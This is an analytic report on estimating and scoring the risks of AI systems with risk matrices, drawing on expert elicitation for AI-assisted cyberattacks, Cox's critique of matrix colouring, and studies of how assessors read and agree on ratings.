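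Since nobody knows the right answers, the study could not measure accuracy. The team instead checked whether experts who were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as people aware of their uncertainty might. The correlation ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts adjusted their ranges sensibly and others hardly at all. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value for attacks without AI, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. The group disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability cannot exceed 1.

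The process takes weeks or months, so the team used human experts for only one of the nine models. For the other eight, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five fictional experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of their quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated one. Even close agreement would have shown only that Claude could reproduce human guesses.

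### Splitting a harm into steps

People find it easier to judge one event than a whole chain of them. The council could split the chance that an answer leads to a lost claim into four parts:

- the chatbot gives a seriously wrong answer: 1 in 500
- the checking program misses it: 1 in 10
- the family relies on it: 1 in 4
- nobody corrects the mistake in time: 1 in 5

Multiplied together, these come to 1 in 100,000. A single test would have to be very large to confirm such a small number, but the parts are easier to estimate separately. A trial of 5,000 questions should turn up about ten serious errors, enough for a rough estimate of the first part. Case files may show how often families discover bad advice in time.

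Each estimate must take the earlier steps into account. The errors that the program misses may be the most plausible ones, such as an answer based on last year's rules. Families would then be more likely to rely on these errors and less likely to discover them. If those two chances rise to 1 in 2 and 2 in 5, the overall likelihood is 1 in 25,000, four times the original figure. Errors in the estimates also multiply, so if all four original estimates are half what they should be, the true figure is 16 times the calculated one.

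Wisakanto and colleagues apply this approach to general-purpose AI. A simple chain might run from the chance that a dangerous ability exists, to the chance that somebody misuses it, to the chance that the misuse does harm. To find these chains, assessors go through a list of the system's abilities, knowledge and connections to the world, and of the areas of life it could damage. They work forwards from abilities and backwards from harms. A matrix then combines the likelihood level with one of six severity levels. The lowest severity level starts at one death or $10 million in damage, far more harm than one housing chatbot is likely to cause, and the highest starts at 500 million deaths.

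Tenfold bands avoid overstating the precision of a rough estimate, but they don't remove the uncertainty. If assessors know the likelihood of each of three steps only to within a factor of ten, the product could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range, which covers three levels of the scale. When a team still disagrees after discussion, the method keeps the highest well-supported estimate. This guards against complacency, but larger teams will tend to report higher risks. The method comes as an early spreadsheet tool that was still in its first user tests. Specialists commented favourably on the design, but Wisakanto and colleagues report no completed assessments, so it is unknown whether two teams would reach similar results.

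The nine cyber models produced actual estimates. For each kind of attack, Murray and colleagues multiplied four factors:

Annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

The team split the chance of success into steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it, and assumed that the attacker must complete every step. A computer then repeatedly drew values from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of possible damage. The team did this for attackers with no useful AI, with the best AI available in October 2025, and with an AI that could solve every task in the two benchmarks.

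With the AI available at the time, estimated damage rose in seven of the nine models, most of all for amateur phishing. It rose significantly further with the AI that could solve everything. The increases came mainly from more attacks in some models, and from more successful or more costly attacks in others.

Estimated damage fell in the other two models, which covered state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that the AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those used for attacks without AI. Leaving out a long tail of very costly attacks lowers the average even if the typical attack is unchanged, so at least part of the fall probably comes from the method.

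The estimates may err in both directions. The models assume that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders don't improve, which would make the estimates too high. Experts also find it hard to allow for rare, enormous losses, which would make the estimates too low. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and consider the models more useful for setting priorities. A developer deciding on a release would also want to know the total cyber risk, but the models cover only nine narrow scenarios.

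### Inferring risk from behaviour

Another approach is to have software estimate risk from a system's behaviour in use. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) treats this risk as a hidden quantity and divides it between the data, the hardware and the model. In the paper's example, an assistant that tells clinicians about medicines is asked about taking two drugs together. It replies confidently, cites no source and recommends no review. The monitoring software had given such a reply a 4% probability, so it flags the exchange. It then puts the data component's risk rating at 0.977, against a limit of 0.3, and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant can give another confident answer.

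The 0.977 is the probability that a hidden variable is above zero, not the share of replies that will hurt somebody. Turning it into a likelihood of harm would require data linking the variable to real injuries, which were missing at the start. Banerjee and Raju chose all the numbers in the example and have not tested the method on a working system. Their mathematical guarantees also depend on conditions, such as well-calibrated predictions, that each user would have to check. For now, CENTRY is a proposal for updating estimates after release, and it offers little help with making the first estimate.

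### The case against numbers

Because the evidence is so weak, some people would rather not use numbers at all. Ziosi and colleagues warn that scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare very different risks. Touzet and colleagues favour numbers but accept that people tend to give a precise figure too much weight even when its accuracy is doubtful.

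Rating a risk with a word or a colour still involves guessing its probability. An official who rates a risk as unlikely under the toolkit has put its probability between 5% and 20%, whether or not they thought of it as a number. If they write down the estimate and how they reached it, a colleague can object to a particular step. Murray and colleagues argue for publishing their figures despite the uncertainty because experts can then see exactly where they disagree. This seems right for likelihood, provided the estimate is a range and is reported with its reasons.

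Numerical estimates are less convincing for harms to people's rights. Ziosi and colleagues observe that discrimination is difficult to capture even with qualitative estimates. The council can count how often residents who write in poor English get wrong answers, but it can't use counts to determine how many delayed payments are as bad as one act of unlawful discrimination. The cyber models measure all harm in dollars, which avoids this question, although cyberattacks can also cause psychological harm and death. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, finance, cybersecurity and submarine operations all combine probability estimates with some fixed requirements. The council could do the same by estimating how often errors happen and separately prohibiting release if the system discriminates unlawfully.

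The likelihood of an unprecedented catastrophe is also difficult to estimate because the estimate rests almost entirely on judgement. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that precision matters less when the possible harm is enormous. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths gives an expected toll of 1,000 deaths, and a 1 in 10,000 chance gives 100. Either could justify strong precautions. The argument works only if the assessor can first show that the chance is more than trivial.

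For the chatbot, a range would be more informative than a single rating. Suppose the 3,000 clean tests included the checking program. Those results would be consistent with a rate of up to one serious error in 1,000 answers. If a quarter of families rely on such an error and a fifth of those never get it corrected, there would be up to one lost claim in 20,000 answers. The chance of at least one lost claim in a day could then be anything from almost zero to 39%, which gives a likelihood rating of 1, 2 or 3 and a risk score of 5, 10 or 15. Under the council's rule, a score of 5 would allow release without a signature, while a score of 15 would prevent release.

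## How risk scores can rank risks wrongly

Better tests would narrow the council's range of scores but would not make the scores reliable, because a matrix can rank risks in the wrong order even when everyone knows their exact likelihood and severity.

Four financial risks, rated with the bands in the UK Government's toolkit, show how scores can rank risks wrongly. The last column gives the expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the amount lost. This is the average loss if the council took the same risk many times.

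| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of losing £20,000 | 5 | 2 | 10 | £18,000 |
| 21% chance of losing £51,000 | 3 | 3 | 9 | £10,710 |
| 19% chance of losing £990,000 | 2 | 4 | 8 | £188,100 |
| 4% chance of losing £100 million | 1 | 5 | 5 | £4,000,000 |

The £990,000 risk scores lower than the £51,000 risk, although its expected loss is more than 17 times as high. Staff who addressed the risks in order of score, highest first, would start with the £20,000 risk and end with the £100 million risk, even though the £100 million risk has an expected loss 222 times as high.

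### Why multiplying the ratings goes wrong

The ratings are ordinal, so multiplying them has no defined meaning. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, observes that nobody would multiply the words "high risk" by "low severity". Replacing the words with 3 and 1 makes the same calculation look sensible.

In the British toolkit, the two scales also grow at different rates. A step from 3 to 4 moves the band's midpoint from 35% to 65% for likelihood, which is less than double, but from £125,000 to £600,000 for severity, which is nearly five times as much. Both steps raise the score by a third, so the score gives large losses too little weight.

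A single score can cover very different risks. A score of 8 can come from a likelihood of 2 and a severity of 4, or the reverse, and the expected loss can be anything from £5,000 to £200,000. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, calls this range compression.

The ranking also depends on where the designer puts the boundaries. If moderate losses began at £55,000 instead of £50,000, the £51,000 risk would score 6 and rank correctly below the £990,000 one. Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel varied a matrix's boundaries and found that a small change could greatly alter the ranking, according to *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a summary of their paper in the oil-industry magazine *JPT*.

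Rating each event separately can also reverse the ranking of risks. Krisper repeats an example of Cox's that uses MIL-STD-882C, a later edition of the American military standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both would arguably get the top frequency rating, so the larger spill is rated a high risk and the smaller one a medium risk. But the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week. A chatbot that makes the same minor mistake in thousands of conversations could escape attention in the same way.

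### Which cells can be red or green

Cox asked what rules a matrix would have to follow to avoid the worst of these errors. The analysis measures likelihood and severity from 0 to 1, divides each into equal bands and defines risk as their product. It then sets three conditions:

- Weak consistency: every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- Betweenness: a risk that grows in both likelihood and severity cannot go straight from green to red without passing through another colour.
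- Consistent colouring: risks of equal size have the same colour. No grid can achieve this fully, because lines of equal risk are curves and the edges of cells are straight. Cox therefore applies the condition only to red and green. A cell is red if it contains risks as large as those in other red cells and none as small as those in any green cell. The rule for green is the mirror image, and amber takes the cells in between.

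Weak consistency implies that a red cell can never share an edge with a green one. For example, two neighbouring cells in the British matrix both cover likelihoods of 20% to 50%, one for losses just below £200,000 and the other for losses just above. If a designer coloured the first green and the second red, a 45% chance of losing £190,000 would be green even though its expected loss, £85,500, is higher than the £52,500 expected from a 25% chance of losing £210,000, which would be red.

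The same reversal can happen at any edge shared by a red cell and a green cell. Two risks on opposite sides of the edge can be arbitrarily close in severity while the green one has a clearly higher likelihood. The green risk is then larger than the red one, which weak consistency forbids. If one cell is above the other instead of beside it, the same argument applies with likelihood and severity swapped.

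Cells in the left column also can't be red, because each includes harms of almost no severity, and so includes risks smaller than some in the green corner cell. The same is true of the bottom row, where every cell includes likelihoods close to zero.

Using all three conditions, Cox proved that every cell in the left column and bottom row must be green, and that no cell in the second column or second row can be red. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post explaining the proofs, shows that this leaves little choice in how to colour a grid. With three colours, a three-by-three grid can have only one red cell, in the top right corner, and a four-by-four grid must have exactly four, in the same corner. The remaining cells outside the left column and bottom row are amber.

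Many matrices in use fail these tests. JPT reports that Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel examined 30 oil and gas papers and found that most coloured their cells inconsistently. The benefits office's small matrix breaks betweenness because its green cell for possible, minor harm touches its red cell for likely, serious harm at a corner. A tiny increase in both likelihood and severity can therefore take a risk from a green 2 to a red 6.

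The council's acceptance criterion fails even weak consistency. It bars any system with a score of 15 or more and requires no signature for scores below 8, so the first range is in effect red and the second green. An 81% chance of losing £51,000 has an expected loss of £41,310, scores 15 and stops the release. The 4% chance of losing £100 million scores 5 and goes through without a signature, although its expected loss of £4 million is almost a hundred times as high.

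A matrix can satisfy Cox's conditions and still rate a serious risk too low. In the consistent three-by-three grid, the whole bottom row is green, so a harm of the greatest severity is rated green even when its likelihood is almost one in three. Few people would accept that rating if the harm were a death. The theorem determines the colours once somebody has chosen the bands, but it doesn't make equal bands suitable for rare disasters.

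### Why so few pairs can be compared

Weak consistency only guarantees that a red risk is larger than a green one. It doesn't determine which of two amber risks is larger, and an amber risk can be larger than a red one. In the consistent three-by-three grid, a red risk can be as low as 4/9 (2/3 × 2/3), while an amber risk can be as high as 2/3.

If risks fall evenly across that grid, one in nine is red and five in nine are green. The chance that a random pair contains one red and one green risk is 2 × 1/9 × 5/9, or about 12%. For the consistent four-by-four grid, it is 22%. The share depends on the colouring and on how the risks are distributed. Cox concludes that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of random pairs, for example less than 10%.

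Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, replies that no tool can reliably compare more than a small fraction of random pairs. This defence is reasonable when assessors have only vague impressions. But the council had a percentage and a sum of money for each of its four financial risks. Multiplying them would have put all six pairs in the right order, whereas the toolkit's scores get only one pair right.

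### When a coin toss would do better

The four risks are an extreme case of a common pattern, called a negative correlation, in which larger losses are less likely. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, expect this pattern in many settings where people use matrices, because risk management has already made the most serious harms rarer. The council's chatbot has the same pattern, with frequent wrong phone numbers and occasional lost claims.

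Cox showed with a two-by-two matrix that this pattern can make the colours worse than useless. Risks that are high on both axes are red, those that are low on both are green, and the rest are amber. The example assumes that frequency falls steadily as severity rises:

frequency = z − severity

Suppose each risk's probability and severity add up to 0.75, where a severity of 1 is a loss of £1 million, and the matrix divides low from high at a probability of 50% and a loss of £500,000. A 40% chance of losing £350,000 is low on both axes, so it is green, with an expected loss of £140,000. A 5% chance of losing £700,000 and a 70% chance of losing £50,000 are each high on one axis, so they are amber, but each has an expected loss of only £35,000. Every green risk of this kind has an expected loss of at least £125,000, and every amber one has less. The matrix therefore ranks any two of these risks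 wrongly when their colours differ, whereas choosing at random would be right half the time.

Vatanpour and colleagues looked for this misranking in real data. They took estimates of how common 12 infections were in Canada between 1987 and 1996, mostly among blood donors, and rated how severe each would be if passed on by transfusion. The rank correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, close to the minimum of −1. Even so, the matrix's colours were in the right order of risk. The green infections differed in risk by a factor of 1,000, which confirms the complaint about range compression.

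The researchers produced a reversal only after generating four imaginary infections from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these were rated amber, with calculated risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while a real virus with a calculated risk of 10 was rated green. They concluded that the theoretical concern was valid but had limited practical scope in this case. The result depends on only 12 infections and on severity values that the researchers assigned by judgement. Their logarithmic bands, each ten times as wide as the one before, probably also prevented some of the errors that Cox found with equal bands.

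### What one cell leaves out

A risk matrix can hide uncertainty even when it ranks risks correctly. After 3,000 clean tests, the council could justify a likelihood rating of 1, 2 or 3, but it has to put the chatbot in one cell. The director sees only that cell and cannot tell a well-supported rating from a guess. Krisper notes that bands also hide how precise an estimate is. A careful estimate of 21% to 23% and a loose one of 21% to 49% would both be rated 3.

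The top severity band usually has no upper limit. In an example from JPT, the highest category starts at $20 million, so a loss of $50 billion, about what BP lost in the Macondo oil-well blowout, would get the same rating as a loss of $20 million. This also affects decisions about safeguards. If the council could reduce its £100 million loss to £2 million, the severity would still be 5, and the score would give no reason to pay for the improvement.

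Staff can also lower a score by dividing a risk into smaller risks, which the UK Ministry of Defence calls "accident splitting". With its checking program, the chatbot has a 9.5% chance of causing a lost claim on a given day, and its score of 10 requires the director's approval. But the team could make one entry for families and another for single people. If each group receives 5,000 answers a day, each entry has a 4.9% chance. Each then counts as rare, scores 5 and needs no approval, although residents face the same danger.

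The opposite problem arises when separate entries have a common cause. Suppose the council runs five services on the same language model, each with a 10% chance of a serious failure this year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five services fail is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. If the only possible cause of failure is a faulty update to the model, all five fail together, and the chance is 10%, 10,000 times as high. The true figure is probably in between, because some failures will come from one service's own data or staff.

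Whether the five services fail independently or from a shared cause, each gets the same risk score, and the expected number of failures is half a service a year. A shared cause even lowers the chance that at least one service fails, from 41% to 10%. But it makes it far more likely that all five fail at once and compete for the same backup staff. Klüppelberg and Stelzer, in *Dealing with Dependent Risks*, warn that risks may be much more dangerous if they tend to occur together and increase the overall severity. Five teams that each fill in a matrix for their own service will miss this, however careful they are. Someone responsible for all five services has to enter the model's failure as a separate risk.

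### The case for keeping the matrix

Talbot accepts most of Cox's criticisms but thinks they matter only when people use a matrix alone, which they rarely do. The discussion a matrix prompts is sometimes more useful than the rating, and the order of the third and fourth risks hardly matters if both get attention.

This defence holds only if assessors define each band and each risk precisely, and organisations have a separate way to decide what to spend money on. The definition of a risk should include its source, the event, what it would affect and the consequence. "Compromise of sensitive information", for example, could mean foreign espionage or a briefcase stolen from a car, which need different ratings and safeguards. On spending, Talbot gives the example of a leaking pipe in an office kitchen, a low risk but so cheap to repair that the repair should not wait until it reaches the top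 of the list. Cox also argues that the categories cannot be the basis for allocating resources.

This defence is convincing when the matrix is used to prompt discussion, since a reversed score does no harm if the people in the room notice it and object. It is weaker when the matrix is used for screening, because the £100 million risk would never reach the top of the list and managers would not get the chance to use their judgement on it. Talbot is also careless in saying that adding the ratings sets the same priorities as multiplying them. Ratings of 1 and 5 rank above ratings of 2 and 3 if the team adds them (6 against 5), but below them if it multiplies them (5 against 6).

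There is little evidence that discussing risks with a matrix leads to better decisions. JPT reports that Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found no published scientific study showing that matrices improve risk management. Krisper, citing the risk author Douglas Hubbard, cautions that talking about risks can feel like an achievement whether or not it helps. Vatanpour and colleagues would keep the matrix to start a discussion, but would not let its output determine the decision.

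### Changing the scales

Logarithmic scales remove the largest reversals. Each band covers a tenfold range, and assessors add the two ratings instead of multiplying them, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The UK Ministry of Defence reproduces a shipping matrix that works this way.

For the four financial risks, this method could score a likelihood of 0.1% to 1% as 1, 1% to 10% as 2, and anything higher as 3. Losses of £10,000 to £100,000 could score 1, with 1 added for each tenfold increase. The £100 million risk then scores 2 + 5 = 7, the £990,000 risk scores 3 + 2 = 5, and the two smaller ones each score 3 + 1 = 4. The only remaining fault is that the two smaller risks tie, although their expected losses are £18,000 and £10,710.

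Smaller reversals are still possible, because one cell covers a hundredfold range of risk. An 11% chance of losing £110,000 scores 5 and a 99% chance of losing £99,000 scores 4, although the second risk has about eight times the expected loss. If two scores differ by one, the lower-scored risk can be at most ten times as large as the other. If they differ by two or more, the order is always right. Narrower bands would reduce the errors further, but *A review of qualitative risk assessment in animal health* cautions that extra levels can reduce confidence in the result when data are scarce.

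Another fix is to colour the cells by expected loss. This would at least show that the British cell for a likelihood of 1 and a severity of 5 can contain enormous risks. But the cell for a likelihood of 2 and a severity of 4 covers expected losses from £10,000 to £200,000, and no single colour suits them all. The council could instead calculate the expected loss for each risk and colour the risk itself. The ranking would then be right, and the grid would only display it.

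Expected loss is also an incomplete measure. In *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, Wall (2011) argues that risk depends on how the decision-maker values the possible outcomes as well as on their likelihood and size. A 4% chance of losing £100 million has the same expected loss as a certain bill for £4 million, but a council that could pay the bill might not survive the larger loss. In Wall's example of earthquake damage, the same cost forecast is a significant risk for someone who regards anything above 20 units as a loss, but an insignificant one for someone whose limit is above about 28. If an analyst chooses a matrix's colours without asking the decision-maker, they therefore mean very little, even when they satisfy Cox's theorem.

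### Using ranges

The UK Ministry of Defence suggests using error bars to show how uncertain a rating is. The chatbot's bar would span three cells, and the council would still need a rule for handling that range. If it used the upper end, the chatbot would have to wait for better tests.

Krisper would abandon the matrix and keep the ranges throughout the calculation, using the same kind of repeated draws that Murray and colleagues used for cyberattacks. This produces a curve showing the chance of losing more than any given amount. Leaders also set their risk appetite as a curve. For example, they might accept a 10% chance of losing over £100,000 but only a 0.1% chance of losing over £10 million. The method handles both the open-ended top category and the uncertainty, and it can include shared causes if somebody models them, but it cannot supply missing evidence. Krisper, who was developing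 a tool of this kind, concedes that quantitative methods can also overlook an important factor, and that years may pass before anyone learns whether an estimate was right.

### A likelihood for every level of harm

*Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025), a study from Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, describes a way to issue weather warnings that keeps the grid but uses more of the information behind it. The forecaster estimates a likelihood for each level of severity. The levels are nested, so "moderate or worse" includes severe and extreme weather. In the study's example for Sydney, the levels are more than 100, 150 and 200 millimetres of rain in 24 hours. The forecaster marks one cell in each column, and the most serious colour among them determines the warning.

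Nested levels, which count the chance of rain at least as bad as each level, prevent a more dangerous forecast from ranking below a safer one, as can happen with separate categories. Suppose a forecast gives a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain, and likelihoods below 10% never lead to a warning. With separate categories, this forecast would produce no warning, but one with an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse would produce a yellow warning. With nested levels, the first forecast also passes the 10% limit, because its chance of at least moderate rain is 27%.

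The council could do the same by estimating the chance that a wrong answer costs a household at least £1,000, at least £5,000 and at least £20,000. It would then no longer have to choose one severity for a harm with several possible outcomes. But even with these nested thresholds, someone could still split the risk between two groups of residents.

Taggart and Wilke also give a formula for scoring forecasts against outcomes. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe, so the bureau can compare people or systems fairly. Taggart and Wilke tested the formula on simulated forecasts and on rainfall forecasts for Tropical Cyclone Jasper, which hit Queensland in 2023. A service that counts lost claims every day could score its assessors this way. The formula would work badly for a developer that releases a few models a year and is trying to predict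 a catastrophe that has never happened.

Another difficulty is that Taggart and Wilke give the bottom row no warning level, as Cox's theorem would also require. They do this because there is always some small chance of bad weather, and the public would otherwise be under a permanent warning. They point out that the matrix used by the Met Office, Britain's weather service, has yellow cells in that row, though in practice its forecasters need some minimum likelihood before they issue a warning. The Sydney matrix would give no warning for a 9% chance of extreme rain if that were the only danger. A weather service may accept this for rain, but a 9% chance of many deaths should be flagged.

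### Separate rules for catastrophes

The UK Ministry of Defence recommends using the matrix to pick out high-consequence issues, which specialists then examine by other methods. The council could require a separate review of any harm above a certain severity, however unlikely it seemed. The £100 million risk would then get a review despite its score of 5.

The toolkit's top band is too broad for this purpose because it includes day-long delays, so reviewers would spend most of their time on late paperwork. The council would need a higher limit, such as a death or a loss it could not recover from, and would have to apply it to each service and to all five failing together. Staff could still avoid the review by rating a possible death as a delay, so somebody outside the project should check the severity ratings just below the limit.

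## How people assign and read risk scores

An outside checker can correct a severity rating only if the checker and the team read the scale the same way. The little research on this is mostly discouraging. Many people misjudge the distance between two cells of a risk matrix, and trained experts often rate the same case differently.

### Reading the grid

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two preregistered randomised experiments with 2,699 members of the British public. Participants judged invented flood risks on scales taken largely from the UK's National Risk Register. Likelihood had five bands, from under 0.2% to over 25%, and severity had five, from "limited" to "catastrophic". The researchers told all participants that each step up a scale meant a fivefold increase in likelihood or severity.

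In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw the risks in an ordinary matrix with rectangular cells, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right, or a short text. They answered eight simple questions, such as which of two risks was more likely, and 18 harder ones. Six of the harder questions were about how many times more likely or severe one risk was than another, and the other 12 were about comparing two reductions in risk. Lowering a likelihood from 15% to 3% removes 12 percentage points and lowering it from 3% to 0.6% removes only 2.4, but each is one step on the scale.

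| Format | Simple questions (out of 8) | Comparison questions (out of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matrix | 6.80 | 7.60 |
| Square cells | 6.71 | 7.20 |
| Growing cells | 6.82 | 7.75 |
| Text only | 6.48 | 7.21 |

Given the number of options for each question, someone guessing at random would get about 5 of the 18 comparisons right, and even the best group got fewer than three more than that. Only the group shown the matrix with growing cells did significantly better than the group shown text (p = 0.038), by half a question, or about 0.15 of a standard deviation. The ordinary matrix, which most organisations use, had no reliable advantage over a paragraph of text.

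The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, also varied the numbers on the axes. Half the participants saw the levels labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and half saw geometric labels of 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The definitions of the bands were either on the axes or in a separate key. These are the average scores on the 18 comparison questions:

| Labels | Definitions | Ordinary matrix | Growing cells | Text only |
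|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | separate key | 7.60 | 7.40 | 7.23 |
| 1 to 5 | on the axes | 7.84 | 8.36 | 7.09 |
| 1 to 625 | separate key | 10.32 | 10.10 | 10.91 |
| 1 to 625 | on the axes | 10.86 | 11.05 | 9.19 |

Geometric labels raised the average from 7.61 to 10.39, about 0.7 of a standard deviation (Cohen's f = 0.41). Some of this gain came from questions asking "how many times more likely?", which people could answer by reading the axis. But most of the effect remained without those questions (f = 0.34).

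Format had a much smaller effect (f = 0.09), and no two formats differed reliably on the comparisons. Moving the definitions onto the axes made no overall difference, though it seemed to help matrix readers and hinder text readers. Text with geometric labels and a separate key did about as well as the best matrix, so the numbers on the scale seem to matter more than the grid.

Geometric labels slightly lowered scores on the simple questions, from 4.81 to 4.67 out of 6, perhaps because the labels were unfamiliar. Whatever the design, people slightly preferred reducing severity to reducing likelihood, even where either choice would lower the risk by the same factor of five.

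About seven in ten participants had never used a risk matrix, and participants looked at only one or two risks at a time, so officials who assess AI systems may do better. But among the 369 people in the second experiment who had used a matrix before, geometric labels still raised the average from 7.88 to 9.92, so experience doesn't seem to remove the problem.

However, the labels have to match the bands. In the UK Government's toolkit, 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 would suit the bands for financial loss fairly well, but labels proportional to the midpoints of the likelihood bands would be about 1, 5, 14, 26 and 36. If the council multiplied these numbers, it would also have to reset its limits of 8 and 15.

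### Colour

In later trials, cell colours also affected choices. Sutherland and Protopopescu report in *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?* that people were biased towards moving a risk from one colour to another. The bias was strongest among highly numerate people, who are the most likely to use matrices at work. The researchers recommend leaving colour out when the aim is to inform people rather than persuade them. Their short summary has no sample sizes or effect sizes, so the strength of the bias is unclear.

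Suppose the council can afford only one of two safeguards, and colours scores of 15 or more red and scores from 8 to 14 amber. The first safeguard cuts the chance of losing £900,000 from 90% to 60%. This reduces the expected loss by £270,000, but the score falls from 20 to 16 and stays red. The second cuts the chance of losing £300,000 from 60% to 40%. This reduces the expected loss by £60,000, and the score falls from 16 to 12, so someone guided by colour would pick the second safeguard because it turns the cell amber.

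Even an unbiased project team might pick the safeguard that moves a system from red to amber, because the council's rule allows amber systems to go live but not red ones. The team has a good reason to care about the colour boundary, although residents would gain more from the other safeguard. Removing the colours would not change this incentive if the limit of 15 remained.

Other research on colour gives only indirect support. Matzen (2025), in *Transparent Risks Revisited*, found evidence that people take darker areas of a wildfire map to be more dangerous. But a red cell doesn't necessarily make people more careful. *Beyond Associations Between Color and Emotion*, a review of experiments on colour, found mixed effects on judgement. Of 50 results on whether seeing red harms test performance, 28 showed no effect.

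Showing people the exact cell of a risk matrix as well as its colour doesn't reliably improve their decisions. *Decision making with risk-based weather warnings* (2018) reports a laboratory experiment, based on the Met Office's warning matrix, in which participants chose whether to pay for protection from a storm. Some saw only the warning colour, some also saw the coloured table, and some saw the table with a tick in the exact cell. More information usually helped and made people trust the warnings more, but it did not always lead to more profitable decisions.

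### Words for likelihood

People often assign a risk score by choosing from a list of words. Sutherland and colleagues cite a well-known example from *Superforecasting*, by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, in which intelligence analysts took the phrase "serious possibility" to mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. That range covers all of the toolkit's "possible" and "likely" bands.

Some matrices define one vague phrase with another. *Hazard Identification and Risk Prioritization Among Vendors and Visitors*, a study of a market in Indonesia, used the descriptions in AS/NZS 4360, an Australian and New Zealand standard. An "unlikely" event "could occur at some time", and a "possible" one "might occur at some time". Two assessors would probably apply that distinction differently. The percentages in the British toolkit avoid this particular problem.

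### When assessors rate the same case

Researchers measure agreement with statistics that allow for chance or for differences between raters. Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the cases. By one common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and 0.75 or more is excellent. Kappa and the ICC are not interchangeable, so studies that use different statistics can be compared only roughly.

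People disagree about the severity of even visible, physical dangers. In *From Cloud to Edge* (2026), a study of software that warns drivers about potholes, pairs of people who graded the severity of the same road hazards had an average agreement (kappa) of 0.453.

One person may also rate the same case differently on another day. *Reliability and agreement during the Rapid Entire Body Assessment* had three people rate the same videos of physical work three times each. For the final level of risk, the novice's ratings had an ICC of 0.38, the intermediate rater's 0.63 and the expert's 0.73. With only one person at each level of experience, this is weak evidence that experience makes ratings more consistent. A software tool had an ICC of 1.00 because it produced identical ratings each time, but this doesn't show that its ratings were correct.

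Reviewers may agree least on the most uncertain cases. In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, reviewers scored summaries of invented research proposals. 55% of reviewers gave the standard proposal its most common overall score, compared with 29% for the version in which both the method and the investigator looked risky. Funding a proposal differs from releasing an AI system, but both decisions involve guessing what will happen.

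### Rating harm from AI

The most direct evidence on AI comes from *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. The answers came from four language models, and the psychiatrists did not know which model wrote each one. They spent 90 minutes practising and discussing their differences before rating the answers on five-point scales with detailed descriptions.

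The psychiatrists still agreed poorly, with a single-rater ICC of 0.161 for the likelihood of harm and 0.186 for its severity. Their disagreements were among the widest on answers about suicide and self-harm, and narrowest on answers about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

The ICC may overstate the disagreement. If most answers get similar ratings, small differences between raters can produce a very low ICC. Across all the scales, a typical rating was only about half a point from the average of the three ratings. But half a point can determine whether a system is released, since a likelihood of 3 instead of 2 is enough to bar the council's chatbot.

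The psychiatrists' ratings of likelihood and severity also had a correlation of 0.914. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the experts relied on one overall sense of risk and did not really separate the two. If so, multiplying the ratings mostly squares a single impression, and the matrix's second axis adds little information.

Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists disagreed because they judged answers by different principles. One mainly considered whether an answer could hurt someone, another whether it would lead the person to seek help, and the third whether it suited the person's culture and circumstances. The third psychiatrist also gave a low score for professional boundaries unless the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI, not a professional. That psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2 on this scale, while a colleague gave scores of 3, 4 and 5. More practice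 with the scale would probably not resolve their disagreement about what a chatbot should say about itself.

The study had only three raters and covered one field of medicine, so it cannot show how much AI assessors disagree in general. Studies of AI incidents suggest that people find it easier to agree on what kind of harm occurred. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), coders classified 150 incidents involving children before discussing them. Their agreement was acceptable on the category of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed and on which cases to flag as worst. Before trusting a score, an organisation would most need to know how closely several teams agree when they independently fill in a likelihood and severity matrix for the same AI system, but no study of this appears to have been published.

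### When the assessors want approval

A team that assesses its own project usually wants the project to go ahead. In *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, Murphy and Matthews (2026) point out that a high rating may delay a release or force the team to pay for more controls. They also warn that the first number somebody mentions can pull later estimates towards it, and that people tend to be too optimistic about their own systems. The argument is plausible, and these biases could easily affect choices such as the period or the category. But Murphy and Matthews did not measure the effect, and there seems to be no study of how much wanting approval shifts scores for AI systems.

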